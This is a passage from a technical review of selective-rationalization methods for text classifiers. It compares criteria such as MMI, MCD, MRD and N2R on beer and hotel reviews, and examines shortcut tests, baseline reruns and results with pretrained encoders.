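MCD's figure for the taste comments is 0.333 bits, a weighted average of two divergences. When a review's taste comments are favorable, they alone make a positive label 75.6% likely. In 82% of these reviews, the smell comments are also favorable and the full text raises the probability to 90%, a divergence of 0.098 bits. In the other 18%, the smell comments are unfavorable and the full text lowers the probability to 10%, a divergence of 1.403 bits.

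MCD and MRD both rank the smell comments above the taste comments by 0.333 bits. MCD also gives the taste comments a better score than noise, so a selector that starts on noise can improve its score by moving to the taste comments, which are the shortcut. MRD scores both taste and noise at zero, as it was designed to do.

### MCD ranks rationales as MMI does

In every row of the table, the information about the label and MCD's divergence add up to 0.531. This holds in general. The derivation is not in the MCD paper, but it needs only the definitions. Averaged over texts, the divergence is

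E[D_KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|Z))] = E[Σ_y P(y|X) log P(y|X)] − E[Σ_y P(y|X) log P(y|Z)]

The first term on the right is −H(Y|X). For the second, take all the texts that produce the same rationale. The average of P(y|X) over these texts is P(y|Z), because the selector sees only the text and so adds no information about the label. The second expectation is therefore −H(Y|Z), and

E[D_KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|Z))] = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; Z)

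I(Y; X) depends only on the data, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing I(Y; Z), which is the MMI criterion. With exact probabilities, MCD therefore ranks all rationales in the same order as RNP, including in every case where the MMI criterion goes wrong.

A code for the label therefore also gets a perfect score. With the code described earlier, a hyphen for unfavorable smell comments and "the" for favorable ones, H(Y|Z) equals H(Y|X) and the divergence is zero. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it concerns d-separation in the graph, while the loss measures dependence in the data. D-separation guarantees independence, but the reverse requires a further assumption, that an open path always produces dependence. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses this assumption as a separate step in its proofs. The code violates it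 because the arrow from the smell comments to the label is still open, yet the comments add no information about the label once the filler word has revealed whether they are favorable.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) distinguishes label leakage, where a selection encodes the label, from feature leakage, where it encodes the values of features outside the selection. The hyphen code involves both. According to *Hide&Seek* (2026), replacing dropped features with a fixed value makes such codes easy to learn, since the predictor only has to learn what one blanked position means. *Hide&Seek* instead fills the gaps with randomly drawn values, so that the predictor can't tell kept features from replaced ones. MCD and MRD both blank dropped words with zeros, as RNP does.

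### What the shared predictor contributes

If MCD's ideal criterion is the same as RNP's, any improvement must come from how MCD estimates and optimizes it. MCD does this differently from RNP in two ways.

The predictor also trains on full texts, which, as with DAR's frozen predictor, don't teach it to associate hyphens with either label. It can still learn the code by treating a lone hyphen differently from a hyphen inside a review, but this takes more learning than in RNP, where the predictor sees only rationales. Training on full texts may also reduce interlocking more than in DMR, because here the predictor gets the labels for those texts.

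The gradient that reaches the selector is different too. The selector has no influence on f_P(X), so minimizing the divergence amounts to minimizing

− Σ_y f_P(y|X) log f_P(y|Z)

This is the output term from DMR, with the shared predictor as its own teacher. DMR uses the term to train the predictor, and MCD uses it to train the selector. MCD's selector learns from a soft target, such as 90% positive, while RNP's learns from the label. When the predictor is nearly certain about every training text, the soft target is almost the same as the label. MCD also differs from RNP by training the predictor on full texts. The experiments don't include a selector trained on the labels with a predictor that also trains on full texts, so they can't show which of the two differences matters.

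A test with a planted code suggests that the combination works. Liu and colleagues repeated the FR paper's first-word test on decorrelated palate reviews, in which RNP's token F1 had fallen to 8.8 with the strongest code. FR and MCD scored:

| How well the planted code matched the label | FR | MCD |
|---|---|---|
| 66–67% | 63.4 | 62.6 |
| 70–71% | 58.1 | 61.4 |
| 75–76% | 51.0 | 63.1 |

MCD's score hardly depends on the strength of the code, although in theory a code is as good as the real evidence. In this test only the selector starts with a code, and the predictor trains on full texts from the beginning. The predictor evidently learns what the words mean before it learns the code.

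The soft target can favor spurious rationales. Suppose the predictor relies on taste comments when given full reviews. Selecting the taste comments then gives a divergence of zero, while selecting the smell comments gives 0.42 bits, even if the predictor classifies them correctly on their own. In DMR, the selector's classification loss limits the influence of a biased teacher. MCD's selector has no such loss and is trained to match the full-text prediction even when that prediction is biased.

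### When MRD stops ignoring a shortcut

The same derivation applied to MRD gives a divergence of H(Y|X₋Z) − H(Y|X). Maximizing it means leaving as little information about Y as possible in the unselected words. Yu et al. (2019) imposed a similar condition, comprehensiveness, alongside the usual prediction loss. According to the MRD paper, earlier methods also used the unselected words, but MRD is new in relying on them alone.

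This criterion does not reward the hyphen code, because removing the hyphen leaves all the evidence in the text. In theory, it protects against degeneration better than MCD does. Its treatment of shortcuts depends on what else the selector has removed. Removing the taste comments does not raise the divergence while the smell comments remain in the review. Once the smell comments are gone, the taste comments are the best evidence left, and removing them too raises the divergence from 0.333 to 0.531 bits. A selector with room for both passages therefore selects both. Under MCD, adding the taste comments to the smell comments brings no gain, so the sparsity penalty can keep them out.

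MRD also weakens when a shortcut nearly duplicates the cause. In the beer model, taste and smell comments agree in 82% of reviews. If they agree more often, removing the smell comments makes less difference:

| Reviews in which taste and smell comments agree | MRD's divergence for the smell comments |
|---|---|
| 82% | 0.333 |
| 95% | 0.115 |
| 99% | 0.025 |
| 100% | 0 |

When the smell and taste comments agree perfectly, MRD gives each the same score as noise. MCD also gives them equal scores, but those scores are 0.531 bits better than noise. A selector trained with MRD gets no signal until it removes both passages together.

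Repetition within the right aspect causes the same problem as it does for CR. A selector that finds one of two equivalent phrases about smell gets no reward for it. The problem is worst at a low sparsity level, when the selector can't cover all the evidence in a long passage.

The divergence also has no upper limit. Suppose the full text gives a positive label a probability of 90%. If the remaining words are uninformative and the predictor predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.531 bits. If they mislead it into predicting 1%, the divergence is 5.5 bits. Until the predictor adapts, the selector can gain more by leaving misleading text than by leaving neutral text. In a review that praises the smell and complains about the taste, both aims favor removing the praise, but they are not guaranteed to agree in general.

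### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* argues for MRD over methods such as INVRAT, whose loss is the MMI term plus λ times a penalty on shortcuts. It measures how strongly training pushes the selector from one selection to another by dividing the drop in loss by the distance the selector's parameters must move.

In the beer model, the MMI loss is 0.469 bits for smell comments, 0.802 for taste comments and 1 for noise. Suppose a penalty adds an amount p to the taste comments only:

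- If p is below 0.198, taste still has a lower loss than noise. A selector that starts on noise may move to the smell comments or to the taste comments.
- If p is above 0.198, noise has a lower loss than taste. A selector that starts on the taste comments may move to the smell comments or to noise.
- At exactly 0.198, taste and noise have the same loss, and only the smell comments attract the selector.

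The right value of λ is hard to find, and no single value works for several shortcuts of different strengths. MRD gives taste and noise equal scores without tuning, as long as the smell comments stay in the text.

Too strong a penalty is less harmful in this example than the argument suggests. A selector may move from the taste comments to noise, but the loss is still 0.531 bits lower for the smell comments than for noise, so training can continue from there. The risk is that the selector takes this detour and could get stuck in a local optimum along the way. The optimum changes only if the penalty also falls on the cause, as INVRAT's does when the environments are badly chosen. The paper supports its argument with final token F1 scores and doesn't measure the paths that selectors take during training.

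### Does the label cause nothing in the text?

MCD's theorem assumes that the label has no effect on the text, and Liu and colleagues consider this natural because people usually collect texts first and annotate them afterwards. The exceptions they mention are images edited after labelling, as in the colored-digit data, and time series in which earlier labels affect what is collected next. For the beer reviews, they write that annotators assign the smell label after reading the comments on aroma.

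The beer dataset, by contrast, comes from *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2012), where hired annotators only marked which aspect each sentence discusses. The website's users wrote the reviews and gave the ratings themselves, and a user may well decide on a score first and then write the review to justify it.

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, accordingly classify review sentiment as a task in which the label causes the text. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tested the direction on the reviews themselves by scoring the sentiment of each sentence and comparing the star rating with two averages. A rating close to the average of all sentences suggests that the reviewer weighed up the points and then decided. A rating close to the average of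 the most intense sentence and the last one suggests that the feeling came first. By this test, the sentiment came first in 44% of Yelp reviews, 46% of Amazon reviews and 61% of app reviews. The test is indirect, since it relies on a psychological rule about how people remember experiences, and it covers only overall ratings, but it makes it unlikely that one direction holds for all reviews.

The overall verdict is the clearest candidate for an effect, and Chang and colleagues describe it as influenced by the smell score. In their three-passage example, the smell passage is the correct rationale, but its MCD divergence is 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.21 bits instead of zero. The verdict alone and the palate passage alone get exactly the same score, while the smell passage and the verdict together get zero. MRD does slightly better, scoring the palate passage at zero and the smell passage at 0.132 bits,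 but it also gives the verdict 0.132 bits.

When the label has effects, the rationale must contain them as well as the label's causes to achieve independence. Because of the collider rule, it must also contain the effects' other causes. For example, if the verdict depends on smell and taste, selecting the verdict makes the taste comments informative about the smell score. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* proves that a feature connected to the label only through a shared effect carries no information about the label until someone observes that effect. The causes, the effects and the effects' other causes form the label's Markov blanket, which a conditional-independence criterion generally finds. The blanket contains only the causes if the theorem's assumption holds.

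The proof relies on a second assumption that the MCD paper doesn't state separately, that every direct cause of the label is in the text. A reviewer who rates a beer's smell has smelled the beer. The smell itself then influences both the comments and the score:

smell comments ← actual smell → smell score

Suppose each of these links holds with probability 0.9, and the brand still links the actual smell to the taste comments. When the smell comments are favorable, a positive score is 88% likely if the taste comments are also favorable and 63% likely if they aren't. The smell comments no longer block the path from taste to score, because they are only an imperfect record of what the reviewer smelled. MCD's divergence is 0.05 bits for the smell comments alone, and adding the taste comments lowers it to zero. This creates a small incentive to select the shortcut, even though the label causes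 nothing in the text.

### The gains reported for MCD and MRD

In Liu and colleagues' tests on the correlated beer reviews, MCD had the highest token F1 at all three sparsity levels on all three aspects, beating the next best method by 2.7 to 13.7 points. The largest lead was on aroma with about 10% of words selected, where MCD scored 65.8 and FR 52.1. Liu and colleagues copied the scores of RNP, INVRAT and Inter-RAT from the Inter-RAT paper, and later reruns of RNP score much higher.

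The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and is zero under the same condition as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Using it instead raised token F1 on palate from 53.1 to 58.0 at the 10% level but lowered it on aroma from 72.8 to 66.2 at the 20% level. Both versions beat the MMI-based methods in every setting, though changing the divergence can affect F1 as much as changing the method.

MRD beat MCD in all 18 settings on beer and hotel reviews, usually by less than two points. Its largest lead was 10.4 points (63.5 against 53.1), on beer palate with about 10% of words selected. On beer reviews, the lead shrank as rationales got longer, from between 1.8 and 10.4 points at the 10% level to less than one point at 30%. On hotel reviews, it grew. This pattern fits the theory, because a selector that can pick more words than it needs is more likely to add text on other aspects when the aspects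 are correlated, and they are less correlated in hotel reviews. But at 30% every method has to select far more words than the annotators marked, which also affects the differences between scores.

### A criterion based on what the predictor can use

In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) propose dropping mutual information for a different reason. They argue that the MMI criterion has diminishing returns. In a restaurant review that contains "The food is very delicious" and "I like it very much", either phrase is enough to predict a positive label. Once the selector has found one, finding the other barely lowers the loss. MRD has the opposite problem, since it rewards the selector only once it has found both phrases.

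They demonstrated the effect on a trained RNP predictor. They took the words that annotators had marked in beer aroma reviews and replaced a varying share with random words from the rest of the same review. As the share of annotated words rose above 60%, accuracy and cross-entropy improved more slowly, while the norm (length) of the encoder's output vector grew faster.

Their method, N2R, uses this norm to train the selector:

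min over the selector of −log ‖Enc(Z)‖₂
min over the predictor of H_c(Y, f_P(Z))

Here Enc(Z) is the encoder's final representation of the rationale. The idea comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. The weight matrices of trained networks tend to have low rank, so they preserve some directions of the input and suppress others. For example, a matrix that maps (a, b) to (a, 0) preserves the length of (1, 0) but maps (0, 1) to zero. Inputs with features the network has learned tend to lie along the preserved directions, so a large norm suggests that the network can use the input. A combined version adds the cross-entropy back to the selector's loss, because the norm is a weak training signal early on, when the selector has found few of the right words.

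With about 15% of words selected, token F1 averaged over five runs was:

| Dataset | RNP | A2I | N2R | N2R with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer: aroma | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel: service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

N2R scores 1.1 to 5.6 points higher than A2I. Liu and colleagues report a 5.1% relative gain on hotel service, but they calculate it from 49.5, the score of the combined version. Using N2R's own score, the gain is 3.2%. On aroma, RNP's scores had a standard deviation of 10.4 points between runs, so N2R's lead over RNP there could come from a few failed RNP runs. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, on the class labels and had it write the rationale. It scored lower than N2R on both beer aspects, 4.7 points higher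 on service and about the same on cleanliness.

Since the norm doesn't depend on the label, N2R's selector gains nothing directly from encoding the label in its choice of words. The combined version restores that incentive. Neither version penalizes spurious rationales. The encoder learns from whatever the selector picks, so taste comments will also produce a large norm if the selector picks them. The beer reviews in these experiments were decorrelated, so whether N2R avoids spurious rationales is largely untested. The closest evidence is a single bird photograph, in which RNP selected mostly water to identify a waterbird and N2R selected the whole bird.

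## Whether the shortcuts go away: comparisons across papers

Most of the evidence for these methods is a rise in token F1. That score can rise because the selector picks fewer shortcuts, but also because it picks fewer stray punctuation marks, the learning rate is better or the training data has changed. A more direct test is to plant a known shortcut in the training reviews and count how often the selector keeps it.

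### Planted punctuation with BERT

Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind in the paper that introduced CR, the method that rewards words whose removal makes the prediction worse. They put a comma or a full stop at the start of each beer review in the training and validation sets, and left the test reviews unchanged. The comma went to 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, and the rest got the full stop. They used only the aroma and palate aspects, because a review's first sentence is usually about appearance.

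Every method used BERT as both selector and predictor, and each selector kept the top 10% of words. The table gives the share of validation reviews in which the selector kept the mark, averaged over five runs. It also gives token F1 on the test reviews after training without and with the marks.

| Method | Mark selected, aroma | Mark selected, palate | Token F1, aroma (without / with marks) | Token F1, palate (without / with marks) |
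|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 97.4% | 55.7% | 27.6 / 18.4 | 22.8 / 18.6 |
| VIB | 97.6% | 23.2% | 30.1 / 20.1 | 23.6 / 21.6 |
| A2R | 60.7% | 39.7% | 29.8 / 26.8 | 25.4 / 22.0 |
| FR | 41.2% | 11.6% | 28.0 / 27.0 | 22.4 / 21.7 |
| INVRAT | 40.3% | 7.2% | 28.3 / 27.9 | 23.8 / 22.5 |
| CR | 37.9% | 3.0% | 39.0 / 37.8 | 26.5 / 23.8 |

A selector that picked words at random would keep the mark in about 10% of reviews. FR, INVRAT and CR selected it no more often than chance on palate, but about four times as often as chance on aroma.

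RNP did what the MMI criterion rewards. Suppose the genuine evidence is right 90% of the time, the mark is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The evidence alone leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the label, and adding the mark reduces this to 0.364, so a selector with room for nine words scores better on the criterion if it keeps both.

VIB again serves as CR without its causal term. Adding the term cut selection of the mark from 97.6% to 37.9% on aroma and from 23.2% to 3.0% on palate. These drops are better evidence that the term helps than its gains in token F1.

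The strength of the planted shortcut may have helped CR. When the evidence and the mark agree, the label they indicate has a probability of 97.3%. Dropping the evidence lowers this by 17.3 points and dropping the mark lowers it by 7.3, which favors ranking the mark lower under CR. If the mark were right 95% of the time, dropping the evidence would lower the probability by 4.4 points and dropping the mark by 9.4, reversing the order. The test used only one shortcut strength, so it can't show whether CR would resist a shortcut more reliable than the evidence.

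FR has no causal term, but its shared encoder reduced the selection rate on aroma to 41.2%, within a point of INVRAT's rate and 3.3 points of CR's. Most of the reduction on aroma is therefore possible without causal reasoning.

INVRAT's result is also weak evidence for invariance. INVRAT never selected the punctuation mark in its original test, where the mark's reliability differed between environments. Here Zhang and colleagues formed the environments from predicted aspect scores, and the mark followed the label at the same 80% rate everywhere. If both environments had the same share of positive reviews, the mark was equally reliable in both, and INVRAT's penalty for selecting it was zero. Something else in its training, such as the tuning or the extra predictor, probably explains why it selected the mark less often than RNP did.

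The test also does not show how much the predictions depended on the mark, since a predictor may ignore a comma that the selector keeps. The test reviews contained no planted marks, so a model that relied on them lost a useful cue but was not misled, as it would have been if the marks had been reversed. RNP's aroma accuracy was 82.4% after training without the marks and 79.0% after training with them. With only 200 test reviews, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so this 3.4-point difference could be chance.

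### The same test with a different learning rate

Zhang and colleagues later retrained FR on the reviews with planted marks, using lower learning rates or fewer epochs. Accuracy and token F1 on the unchanged test reviews were:

| Model | Aroma, accuracy / token F1 | Palate, accuracy / token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FR, original settings | 84.5% / 27.0 | 76.2% / 21.7 |
| FR, one tenth of the learning rate | 73.2% / 40.2 | 71.8% / 29.3 |
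| FR, one fifth of the learning rate | 65.3% / 42.7 | 71.7% / 34.7 |
| FR, half the epochs | 78.0% / 39.0 | 76.3% / 32.6 |
| CR | 85.0% / 37.8 | 73.0% / 23.8 |

All three retuned versions have a higher token F1 than CR on both aspects. On aroma, retuning lowered accuracy, so a user without annotations who chose settings by accuracy would probably have kept the original version, which has worse rationales. On palate, halving the epochs raised F1 by 10.9 points without lowering accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the retuned models selected the mark, so we can't compare them with CR on shortcuts.

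These runs also show that token F1 is only loosely related to shortcut use. On the same test reviews, FR at one fifth of the original learning rate scored 35.4 on aroma after training on ordinary reviews and 42.7 after training on reviews with the planted mark. Agreement with annotators was higher when the training data contained a shortcut, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

### Rerunning the baseline

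Published comparisons on the correlated beer reviews mostly use token F1, and many of their baseline scores come from earlier papers. The INVRAT and Inter-RAT scores in the MCD experiments came from the Inter-RAT paper. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, the MRD paper, kept those scores but replaced the old RNP scores with scores from a rerun over five random seeds. Standard deviations for the rerun are in parentheses.

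| Aspect | Sparsity level | RNP, reused | RNP, rerun | Inter-RAT, reused | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10% | 23.6 | 60.0 (1.2) | 54.6 | 63.9 |
| Appearance | 20% | 42.0 | 73.5 (1.8) | 68.6 | 82.3 |
| Appearance | 30% | 30.5 | 70.3 (1.9) | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Aroma | 10% | 37.6 | 43.5 (21.7) | 51.1 | 65.8 |
| Aroma | 20% | 43.5 | 67.7 (2.4) | 52.8 | 72.8 |
| Aroma | 30% | 36.4 | 53.9 (5.4) | 49.6 | 60.4 |
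| Palate | 10% | 24.0 | 52.4 (1.2) | 40.2 | 53.1 |
| Palate | 20% | 27.8 | 47.0 (2.1) | 36.4 | 50.5 |
| Palate | 30% | 22.6 | 34.0 (7.0) | 32.8 | 42.9 |

The rerun raised RNP's score by 23.8 points on average, without any new training term. RNP now scores higher than the reused INVRAT results in all nine settings and higher than the reused Inter-RAT results in eight. The exception is aroma at 10%, where RNP's mean is 43.5 with a standard deviation of 21.7 across runs. Four runs at about 54 and one near zero would give those figures, so RNP probably beat Inter-RAT there too whenever training did not collapse.

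MCD's average lead over RNP shrinks from 30.8 points to 7.0 when RNP is rerun, so more than three quarters of the apparent improvement came from the old baseline. The remaining lead is only 0.7 points on palate at 10%, and it averages 5.1 points without the unstable aroma setting. MRD leads the rerun RNP by an average of 9.4 points.

### Do the data match?

The old and new RNP scores come from different training sets drawn from the same collection of reviews. The Inter-RAT experiments left the classes unbalanced, with 94% of the appearance reviews positive. The MRD experiments, like the earlier MCD experiments, downsampled the positive reviews until the two classes were equal in size.

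When 94% of labels are positive, the label has an entropy of only 0.33 bits, compared with 1 bit for balanced labels. A model that always answers "positive" is right 94% of the time, so the selector can reduce the loss only a little by finding the right words. The learning rate also differed, at 0.001 in the Inter-RAT experiments and 0.0001 in the MRD experiments. No experiment has varied the class balance and the learning rate separately, so the cause of RNP's improvement is unknown.

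Yue and colleagues trained Inter-RAT and RNP on the same unbalanced reviews, so Inter-RAT's lead is real in that setting. But it may come from coping better with unbalanced labels rather than from avoiding shortcuts. MCD's lead over the reused scores combines the effects of its criterion and of balancing the data. The rerun RNP's lead over Inter-RAT doesn't prove that Inter-RAT is worse, because nobody reran Inter-RAT on the balanced beer reviews.

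The hotel reviews allow a fairer comparison because their labels are balanced and the MRD experiments include new runs of Inter-RAT on them. RNP scored higher than Inter-RAT in six of nine settings, averaging 35.6 to Inter-RAT's 31.3. Inter-RAT did better mainly at the 30% level, where some RNP runs collapsed. However, Inter-RAT has less to gain on hotel reviews, where the aspects are less correlated, and researchers testing a rival method may not have found its best settings.

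The MRD experiments also include NIR, a 2023 method that adds noise to the selected words during training and uses no causal criterion. On beer appearance at 30%, NIR scored 73.3, close to MCD (73.4) and MRD (73.5). On hotel cleanliness at 10%, it scored 37.6, higher than both. It was less stable, averaging 23.1 with a standard deviation of 18.6 on beer palate at 10%.

### How many selected words can be about the wrong aspect?

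Precision says more about natural shortcuts than F1 does. If 94.2% of the selected words are in sentences about the target aspect, at most 5.8% can come from passages about other aspects only. Some of that remainder may be neutral text, so the figure is an upper limit on shortcut selection. At the 10% level, the share of selected words outside the target passages was:

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
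|---|---|---|---|
| RNP, reused | 67.6% | 55.2% | 75.4% |
| INVRAT, reused | 57.4% | 58.8% | 65.1% |
| Inter-RAT, reused | 34.0% | 44.6% | 65.4% |
| RNP, rerun | 20.8% | 39.0% | 41.5% |
| MCD | 5.8% | 15.4% | 39.1% |
| MRD | 6.4% | 13.4% | 29.3% |

On appearance, little of the text that MCD and MRD select can be about the wrong aspect. On palate, almost 30% of MRD's selection and almost 40% of MCD's could still be shortcuts. These upper limits stop being informative at higher sparsity levels, because a selector that keeps 30% of a review has to include text outside the target passage.

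Nearly four fifths of the words RNP selected for appearance were about appearance, even though it had no protection against shortcuts and the aspects were correlated. The small beer model predicts this result when training goes well, so part of what earlier papers attributed to the criterion was probably a failure of training.

A count of wrong-aspect words would be better than an upper limit, and it would need no new annotation, because the beer annotators recorded which aspects each sentence discusses. The papers instead print single examples, which can't establish a rate. In one review from the MRD paper, where the score being predicted was for appearance, RNP selected comments on taste, MCD selected comments on both appearance and aroma, and MRD selected only comments on appearance.

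### Who has repeated the experiments?

FR, DAR, MCD, MRD, A2I and N2R come from overlapping teams around Wei Liu at Huazhong University of Science and Technology. Their papers use similar code and data, so the scores are easier to compare, but they have little outside confirmation. Zhang and colleagues, at the University of California, Irvine and the company IQVIA, come closest to testing FR and INVRAT independently, though they use BERT and shorter reviews.

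Even RNP's scores on the decorrelated reviews vary between research groups. With about 10% to 12% of words selected, they differ by 6 to 11 points between the CAR paper and the A2I experiments by Liu and colleagues, depending on the aspect. On aroma and palate, the differences are larger than the roughly three points A2I added to RNP. Because a published RNP score comes from one group's run, a new method has to be compared with a baseline that uses the same code and tuning.

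### BERT and ELECTRA

Pretrained language models usually improve text classifiers, but in selective rationalization they have often made the rationales much worse. The following token F1 scores are for beer appearance in the decorrelated reviews, with the models selecting about as many words as the annotators marked. ELECTRA is a pretrained model, used here in a small version.

| Method | Recurrent network | ELECTRA | BERT |
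|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 72.3 | 13.7 | 14.7 |
| FR | 82.8 | 14.6 | 29.8 |
| DAR | 79.8 | – | 72.8 |
| MCD | 80.1 | 85.2 | 87.1 |

Annotators marked 18.5% of the words, so selecting 18.5% of the words at random would give an F1 of about 18.5. RNP with BERT scored below that. VIB and SPECTRA, two other variants of RNP, scored 20.5 and 28.6. In the DAR experiments, a separate run of RNP with BERT scored 20.5 but classified 92.1% of reviews correctly, so the predictor usually got the label right from words hardly more relevant than a random sample.

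FR behaved similarly with ELECTRA. In a second set of runs, FR's F1 was 18.0 on appearance, 56.7 on aroma and 11.3 on palate. The appearance and palate scores are at chance level, yet accuracy was still 86.5% on appearance and 78.0% on palate. MCD scored 85.2, 82.3 and 61.6 on the three aspects.

Scores at chance level suggest that the selector is encoding the label in its choice of words rather than relying on a shortcut. A selector that kept only comments on taste would score close to zero on appearance, whereas one that scattered its choices over the review would score about as well as random selection. In any case, decorrelated reviews mainly test for degeneration.

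*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* offers an explanation based on correlation. If the representation of the true rationale resembles that of another part of the text, the other part also predicts the label. The paper found stronger correlations of this kind in BERT than in recurrent networks. These correlations could explain why a selector confuses aspects, but it is less clear that they explain random-looking selections. The paper presents them only as a possible cause of degeneration.

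DAR, MCD and MRD, which keep reasonable scores with BERT, all train a predictor on complete texts. RNP, VIB, SPECTRA and FR do not. This suggests that training on full texts protects the rationale when the encoder is powerful, and that the conditional-independence criterion may contribute little. Testing a version of RNP whose predictor also trains on full texts would distinguish between the two explanations.

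On correlated reviews at the 10% level, MRD with BERT scored 54.6 for appearance and 55.1 for aroma, compared with 39.0 and 49.1 for CR. For appearance, the standard deviation over five seeds was 8.8 points, and 15.2 for precision alone. MRD's rationales were worse with BERT than with recurrent networks, with which it scored 65.7 and 68.1.

The comparison with CR has another weakness: the CR scores come from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which used shorter reviews and a smaller test set than those listed for MRD. The MRD paper explains that some methods become very sensitive to their settings with BERT, and that there weren't enough computing resources to tune them all.

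The MCD paper gives a similar warning and recommends testing claims on small models until researchers understand the problem. Comparisons on small models take less compute and are more stable, but a training term that works only with recurrent networks is of limited use when most text classifiers are pretrained. MCD's 87.1 is the most encouraging of these results, but it covers only one aspect of one dataset, with no reported spread between runs.

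### Comparisons with a large language model

Two papers from 2025 compare selectors with Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and colleagues report that A2I performs comparably to or better than the language model. For the N2R comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model and, separately, prompted it with one positive and one negative review, each with its rationale.

The prompted model was given no limit on the length of its rationales, because language models count poorly, so its token F1 isn't directly comparable with that of a selector held to 15% of the text. It sometimes added other text to its rationale. It also had two annotated examples showing which aspect of the beer matters, an advantage over the selectors, which received no annotations.

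A language model reads the whole review before it answers, so a well-chosen rationale doesn't show that the label depends on those words. A comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 also doesn't show how current models would do. Planting a shortcut and changing it in the test reviews would work as a test for language models, as it does for selectors.

### A test that could settle a claim

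A convincing test could plant two shortcuts in the decorrelated beer reviews. One would be a punctuation mark, and the other would be a favorable or unfavorable sentence about palate copied from another review. The test would include both because a selector may treat real language differently from punctuation. Each shortcut would match the aroma label in 90% of reviews in one environment and 70% in the other. INVRAT would receive the environment labels, and the other methods would train on the pooled reviews.

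Two more training sets would serve as controls. In one, the shortcuts match the label 80% of the time in both environments, so there is no difference between environments for the invariance penalty to act on. If INVRAT also avoids the shortcuts there, something other than invariance is responsible. In the other, the shortcuts match the label 50% of the time and so carry no information about it, which would let us measure how often each selector keeps them anyway.

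Every method should get the same number of tuning runs over the same range of learning rates and training lengths. The selected run should be the one with the highest accuracy on validation reviews that contain the shortcuts at the same rates as the training data, because a user who doesn't know the shortcut can't build a shifted validation set. Each method also needs a control in the same code. For INVRAT and CR, the control is the same model with the weight on the extra term set to zero. For MCD, the control is an RNP selector whose predictor also trains on full texts.

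The test set would contain three versions of each review, one where the shortcut comma agrees with the label, one where it is removed, and one where it points to the opposite label. The selector would run again on each version. The researchers would count how often it keeps the comma and how often the prediction changes between the first and third versions. The second count is more important because the selector could encode the comma's meaning through its choice of other words. The comma's selection rate would then be zero, although the prediction still depended on it.

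The researchers would also give the predictor complete reviews to detect codes that don't involve the planted shortcuts. RNP's predictor failed this check on hotel cleanliness. The check is too easy for MCD, because its predictor trains on complete reviews. A newly trained attacker like A2I's would be a stricter test. MRD would first need a predictor trained on its finished rationales.

Five random seeds are too few when training sometimes collapses. If one run in five fails, as RNP's aroma scores suggest, there is a 33% chance that all five runs succeed and the problem goes unnoticed. With twenty runs, the chance falls to about 1%. Papers should report each run's results separately, because an average of 43.5 can come from a mediocre method or from a good one that occasionally fails completely.

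A training term would pass if, in nearly every run, reversing the shortcut changed about as few predictions as in the 50% control, but changed many more when the same code ran without the term. Token F1 and accuracy on the reviews without the shortcut would measure any loss in performance from adding the term.
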